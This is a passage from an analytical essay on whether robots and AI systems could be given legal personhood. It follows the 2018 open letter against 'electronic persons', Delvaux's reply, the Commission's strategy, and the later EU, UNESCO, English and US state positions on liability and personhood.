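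But the peculium suits contracts better than accidents. The supplier can check the fund and refuse the order, but a visitor injured at the front door has no chance to check it first. The Romans had a separate rule for injuries, under which the master had to pay for the damage or hand the enslaved person over to the victim. Handing over a second-hand care robot would cover little of a €100,000 claim. For accidents, Pagallo proposes a "digital peculium" built into shared self-driving cars, as a counterpart to the public funds that compensate road victims in Italy. This is close to the compensation fund the Parliament had already listed among its other options.

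### A status made for robots

The largest gap in the signatories' argument is that it covers only existing models, while the Parliament had suggested a *specific* status for robots. Even if the natural person, the company and the trust all fit badly, lawmakers could design something new. The signatories didn't try to show that no new design could work, which they needed to do to justify the words "whatever the legal status model".

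Mocanu discusses one candidate, which German lawyers call *Teilrechtsfähigkeit*, or partial legal capacity. An entity with this status has only the capacities that particular rules give it. German courts have applied the idea to unborn children and to companies that their founders have set up but not yet registered. Applying it to robots would resolve most of the signatories' worry about human rights, because lawmakers would have to justify each capacity they gave a robot. Under full personhood, they would instead have to justify each right they withheld, such as the right to wages.

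Mocanu would go further and treat personhood as a gradient, with an entity's place depending on both the number and the kind of its rights and duties. She admits she has only sketched this theory. Her German precedents are also of limited help, because a robot is neither on its way to becoming a full legal person, like an unborn child or an unregistered company, nor made up of people, like an association of homeowners. German jurists defined the idea behind these precedents in the 1930s, and Mocanu acknowledges that it was used to deprive Jews of their rights.

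Bertolini and Episcopo are more sceptical about intermediate categories, arguing that a thing either can hold rights or can't. They find no reason in the nature of present robots to make them legal subjects, but they object to ruling out personhood in every case. For example, they suggest that a lawmaker might give trading software on capital markets a narrow legal personality and register it, so that everyone could see what it may do and whom it represents.

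They acknowledge that this would change little. For liability, personhood would mainly cap what a victim can recover, which a simple limit on damages could also do.

A few months after the letter, Zevenbergen, Finlayson and colleagues, in *Appropriateness and Feasibility of Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, asked what would have to be true before personhood made sense. They named five conditions:

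- **Technological:** people can tell where one AI system ends and another begins.
- **Economic:** the gains are known, and so is who would receive them.
- **Legal:** there is evidence that existing law is insufficient.
- **Moral:** the system can suffer in some form and has some intrinsic worth, such as an ability to reason about its own existence and duties.
- **Social:** people can assess the effects of AI that they can't tell apart from humans.

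They concluded that the conditions were unmet and unlikely to be met soon, although they discussed only the first four in any detail and said almost nothing about the social one.

The legal condition is more convincing than the moral one, which seems out of place if the purpose is compensation. Zevenbergen and colleagues themselves write that a legislature can grant legal personhood at will, and they have to stretch the idea of suffering to cover a company's financial losses. In support of the legal condition, they list several doctrines that lawmakers could try first, such as the rules that make owners pay for damage their animals cause.

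The technological condition has become harder to meet since 2018. Suppose the care robot's software runs in a data centre and also controls 10,000 other robots. The legal person could be the machine, the software, or the copy of the software that controls that one robot. If it is the software, compensation for an accident in Lyon could use up the money meant for a victim in Warsaw. If it is the machine, its owner could scrap it and move the software into a new one. Lawmakers could settle this by registering each machine with its own fund, but they would have to settle it before anyone could sue.

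The signatories would answer these proposals best if they stopped defending their list of models and instead asked, of any new model, who acts for the robot when a victim sues, who pays, and why the arrangement needs a new legal person.

Bayern can answer the first question, since an operating agreement can specify what the software decides and a lawyer on retainer can appear in court. He doesn't say who would fund the claims. The peculium is an answer to the second question, but an owner supplies its money and it doesn't require personhood. On the third question, Mocanu reports an argument much like Lucchetti's, that a victim could deal with one AI system instead of many firms, but insurance can provide that benefit too.

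This reply doesn't show that every possible status is inappropriate. Supporters would still need to find a kind of robot for which personhood would work better than insurance, a fund and a register. Bertolini and Episcopo think such cases may exist, but they name only trading software and don't show that a register alone would be insufficient for it.

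## How the Parliament, the Commission and later lawmakers responded

Mady Delvaux, who had steered the resolution through the Parliament, responded in a press release on 13 April 2018, the day after the letter became public. According to Hansens's report for the news agency Agence Europe, *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she said that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study what a legal status would imply. She also accused the signatories of having read only part of her report, and said this surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it.

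Nevejans fits that description, since she wrote the committee's study. If Delvaux meant her, the accusation is hard to believe, because Nevejans had criticised the draft in detail. It may be fairer to other signatories, who could have signed based only on the one paragraph Nevejans sent them.

Delvaux added that she personally preferred to hold liable the person best placed to prevent a risk. If the manufacturer of the care robot that learned to hurry to the door could have capped its indoor speed, and the woman who owned it could not have known what it was learning, the manufacturer would pay. Delvaux cited paragraph 53 of the resolution for this approach, but that paragraph only asks the Commission to assess whether it or strict liability would be better. In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), an interview published six days later, she also recommended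 compulsory insurance. Nevejans had wanted much the same in 2016, with humans liable and insurance covering them. The two disagreed mainly about whether electronic personhood was worth studying at all.

Delvaux's preference predated the letter. In her opening speech in the debate on 15 February 2017, she named strict liability and risk management as two options for liability and didn't mention electronic persons, according to the European Parliament's transcript, *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017). She had been more open to the idea elsewhere, telling Weng in *A European perspective on robot law* that an electronic personality "could be a possible way forward", though only after lawmakers had dealt with self-driving cars and drones. In April 2018 she told Delcker that the Parliament might conclude "that it is not a good idea". She said her main aim had been to start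 a public debate, but she was "more and more convinced" that existing law could not cope with self-learning machines.

According to Cato Unbound's *A Gradual Way Forward* (2018), Delvaux's assistant and a former member of the Parliament both traced the idea of electronic personality to Andrea Bertolini, the Italian scholar who later wrote sceptically about robot personhood with Episcopo, and to Alain Bensoussan, a technology lawyer in Paris. Delvaux named the same two men to Leaders League. She described their proposal as a way to raise money for a victim when a robot's autonomy meant that nobody else could be held liable.

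That version is much easier to defend than the one the signatories attacked, because a liable manufacturer would stay liable even if the robot had personhood. But paragraph 59(f) refers to robots making good "any damage they may cause", with no such restriction, and the signatories could hardly have guessed that one was intended. Delvaux acknowledged in the interview that consumer associations and experts feared companies would take bigger risks if they no longer had to answer for their products.

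### How far the signatories misread the resolution

Delvaux was right that the Parliament had asked for a study and not proposed a law. The printed letter quotes paragraph 59(f) of the resolution but omits paragraph 56 and the five alternatives to 59(f), so anyone who knew the resolution only from the letter would have thought the Parliament much keener on electronic persons than it was.

Delvaux's point about human rights is weaker. The signatories had raised human rights only against the natural-person model. Delvaux had the company model in mind, which they had rejected separately, though only in a sentence.

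The fact that the Parliament only wanted a study does little to weaken the objection. If electronic personhood can't work in any form, the sensible time to object is before the Commission spends money on it. The Parliament had also already commissioned a study, and its author was now leading the campaign against electronic personhood, which weakens the reply that a study is needed to find out whether it can work.

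Some members of the Parliament had read the passage much as the signatories did. In the debate before the vote, the Czech liberal Dita Charanzová called on colleagues to "reject that we are creating 'electronic persons'", which she considered pure science fiction. Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, warned against thinking about robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator*. She opposed electronic personality because it would shift responsibility away from people, by which she meant users. She disliked strict liability for manufacturers for the same reason, so her position differed from Sharkey's. Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right group, answered that the report was "prescriptive only on one element: robots are not human".

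The signatories exaggerated how committed the Parliament was to electronic personhood, but legislators had already made the same complaint about science fiction in the chamber fourteen months earlier.

### "Robot rights" in the press

Many headlines presented a question about compensation as one about rights. De Maesschalck (2018), in *Eurocrats slammed for wanting to give rights to robots*, wrote of a proposal "to grant personhood status to intelligent robots". TechSPARK's headline warned that rights for robots could endanger humanity. Lexing's *Pour ou contre un statut juridique pour les robots?* (2018) began by attributing the proposal to the Commission, which the signatories were asking to reject it. This mistake is strange because Bensoussan founded Lexing, a network of law firms.

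The letter probably encouraged the talk of rights. Paragraph 59(f) gives robots a duty to pay and doesn't mention dignity, wages or citizenship, all of which the signatories brought up when they discussed the natural person. But reporters were already drawn to the subject before the letter was written. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You're Sorry* observed that the passage on electronic persons, halfway through a long report, had drawn everyone's attention, perhaps because killer computers from films are more entertaining than robot insurance.

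Some of the coverage did address financial incentives. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who was not involved in the letter, told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would set "the wrong incentives for manufacturers". Nevejans had made the same point to Delcker.

### Did the letter influence the Commission?

The European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the AI strategy that had prompted Nevejans's campaign, on 25 April 2018, thirteen days after the letter became public. The strategy does not mention electronic personhood or the letter, and refers only in passing to the Parliament's "wide-ranging recommendations" on robotics.

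The Commission did take up the problem behind 59(f). It accepted that advanced robots might act in ways nobody had foreseen when they were deployed, and that some established liability rules might need rethinking. It promised to issue guidance on the product liability directive and report on gaps in the law by mid-2019. It also promised to set up an expert group on liability, which rejected electronic personhood in 2019.

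Going by the dates, the letter could have helped keep personhood out of the strategy. The strategy refers to a declaration that 24 member states signed on 10 April, so officials were still editing it in the last two weeks before its release. They may also have heard of the letter before its publication, while Nevejans was collecting signatures. But to show that the letter changed the text, one would need an earlier draft in which the Commission had endorsed personhood or at least left it open, and Nevejans herself had warned only that this might happen.

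The Commission's actions in 2017 suggest that it was never very interested in electronic personality. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, did not address the idea when he replied for the Commission in the Parliament's debate that February. He listed the EU laws that already applied to robots, said that the Commission was consulting on liability and evaluating the product liability directive, and asked for "broader consultation" before anyone drew conclusions about new laws.

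Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, lists the Commission's formal reply to the resolution. The reply is probably the paper of 16 May 2017 that the National Law Review described, which announced work on product liability and safety, insurance and certification for self-driving cars, and research funding. These plans are much closer to the 2018 strategy than to paragraph 59(f).

By then the Commission had also heard other objections. When it consulted the public on the product liability directive, COMECE, which represents the EU's Catholic bishops, objected specifically to paragraph 59(f). On 31 May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body of employers, trade unions and other groups, debated an opinion on AI. Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) had announced beforehand that members would express conflicting views, "especially on the question of legal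 personality for robots". The committee opposed any legal status for robots, arguing that makers would take less care once liability passed to the machine, and that the comparison with companies failed because a human is always ultimately responsible for a company.

That last argument is nearly the same as the signatories' objection to the company model, and the committee made it ten months before Nevejans wrote her letter. The Commission's strategy cites the committee's opinion in the same sentence as the Parliament's resolution. If anyone outside the Commission persuaded it not to pursue personhood, the documentary evidence is stronger for the committee than for the signatories. The letter may have made officials more comfortable with a decision they had already taken, but there's no good evidence that it changed their minds.

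The Commission's silence on electronic personhood was not necessarily a decision against it. Pagallo begins by noting that the Commission's announcement of the strategy does not mention the idea, but in his conclusion he recommends that lawmakers skip full personhood "as the EU Commission suggested". The Commission had made no such suggestion, and its silence left it free to return to the idea later.

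Pagallo also quotes a comment in the journal *Nature*, which he dates to 25 April as well. It warned that electronic personhood "risks misplacing moral responsibility, causal accountability and legal liability" for robots' mistakes and misuses. Pagallo answered that lawmakers should treat this as an empirical question. Whether liability is misplaced depends on the arrangement, since a robot with a registered fund that covers its likely damage differs from one with an empty account. He is right, but any such experiment would have to measure whether the humans behind a robot become more careless, which is the concern the *Nature* comment raises.

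### The official texts of 2019 to 2021

In June 2019 the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which was separate from the experts on liability, urged lawmakers not to establish legal personality for AI systems or robots. The group thought personhood was inconsistent with human agency and accountability and would create a serious moral hazard, in which people take less care because somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes.

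The letter could easily have reached this group through Raja Chatila, a signatory who was also a member. Catelijne Muller, who had drafted the Economic and Social Committee's opinion, was a member too. Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* quoted her as wanting "machines remain machines" to be the rule. The group's reasons are closer to Muller's than to the letter's, because moral hazard was central to her committee's case and the printed letter doesn't mention it.

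The Parliament abandoned electronic personhood, the last option in paragraph 59, on 20 October 2020, after Delvaux had left. In a resolution on civil liability for AI, its members stated that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they cause is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them. This is the signatories' technical argument without their claim that lawmakers had overrated robots, and it is better without it. The members asked instead for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, backed by compulsory insurance, the first option in paragraph 59.

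A second resolution that day, on intellectual property, rejected legal personality for a reason the signatories hadn't considered. Members feared that it would weaken the incentives for human authors and artists. That concern is unrelated to liability for injuries, so by 2020 the debate had extended well beyond accidents.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. It provides that ultimate responsibility must always lie with natural or legal persons and that AI systems should not themselves receive legal personality. UNESCO may have influenced the open letter on this point rather than the reverse, since one version of the letter apparently cited the UNESCO commission's 2017 report.

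These texts agree that AI should not be a legal person, but they don't establish that the law could never make it one. In *AI and the law*, a speech at a Vatican symposium in October 2021, Michael O'Flaherty (2021) said there was "nothing impossible" about giving legal personality to an AI entity, since the law had done it for corporations. He was then director of the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which advises on the Charter that the signatories thought robot personhood might contradict. He was talking about what the law can do, not what it should do. But the signatories had claimed that personhood was inappropriate under every model, and his examples count against any version of that claim that rests on legal impossibility.

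EU policy has not changed since then. *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* (Pizzetti, 2025) describes the Union as treating even the most advanced AI systems as mere products with different levels of risk.

### England and the American states

The option has since reappeared outside the EU. In a July 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales, the statutory body that recommends law reforms, raised the possibility of granting some AI systems legal personality. It called this a radical option, did not propose it, and doubted that current systems were advanced enough.

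The Law Commission's reasoning starts with the liability gap, as the European Parliament's did in 2017. The Commission also recognised the danger that developers would use an AI system with legal personality as a shield against liability. England had left the EU before the 2024 product liability directive, so a victim there can't rely on its new rules about software and disclosure of evidence. The gap is therefore somewhat wider than in France or Germany, and English lawyers have more reason to consider unusual remedies. That doesn't make personhood the best remedy, because the UK Parliament could copy the directive.

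Several American states, by contrast, have ruled out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. Both laws also deny personhood to parts of nature. Idaho's covers animals and features of the environment, and Utah's covers land, bodies of water, plants and weather. Legislators were largely reacting to campaigns for the rights of nature, like the one that made the Whanganui river a legal person, and included AI in the same bans.

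Such a ban may also accomplish less than it seems to, because denying personhood to AI does not affect Shawn Bayern's scheme, in which the legal person is the company, not the program. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 comes closer to blocking the scheme, because it would also bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as directors or managers of a company. The bill would also declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to marry.

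The Ohio bill addresses who should pay for harm, a question the signatories left open. It makes owners and users responsible for harm, and developers and manufacturers liable for defects under ordinary product liability principles. The woman with the care robot might therefore have to pay for the visitor's hip even though she had followed the manual, a result that Nevejans and Delvaux would probably not have chosen.

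The 2018 letter is of limited use in these disputes because its human-rights argument depends on European texts that don't bind American states. Opponents of AI personhood still quote it, mostly in academic writing. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that starts from the Parliament's 2017 resolution, is one example.
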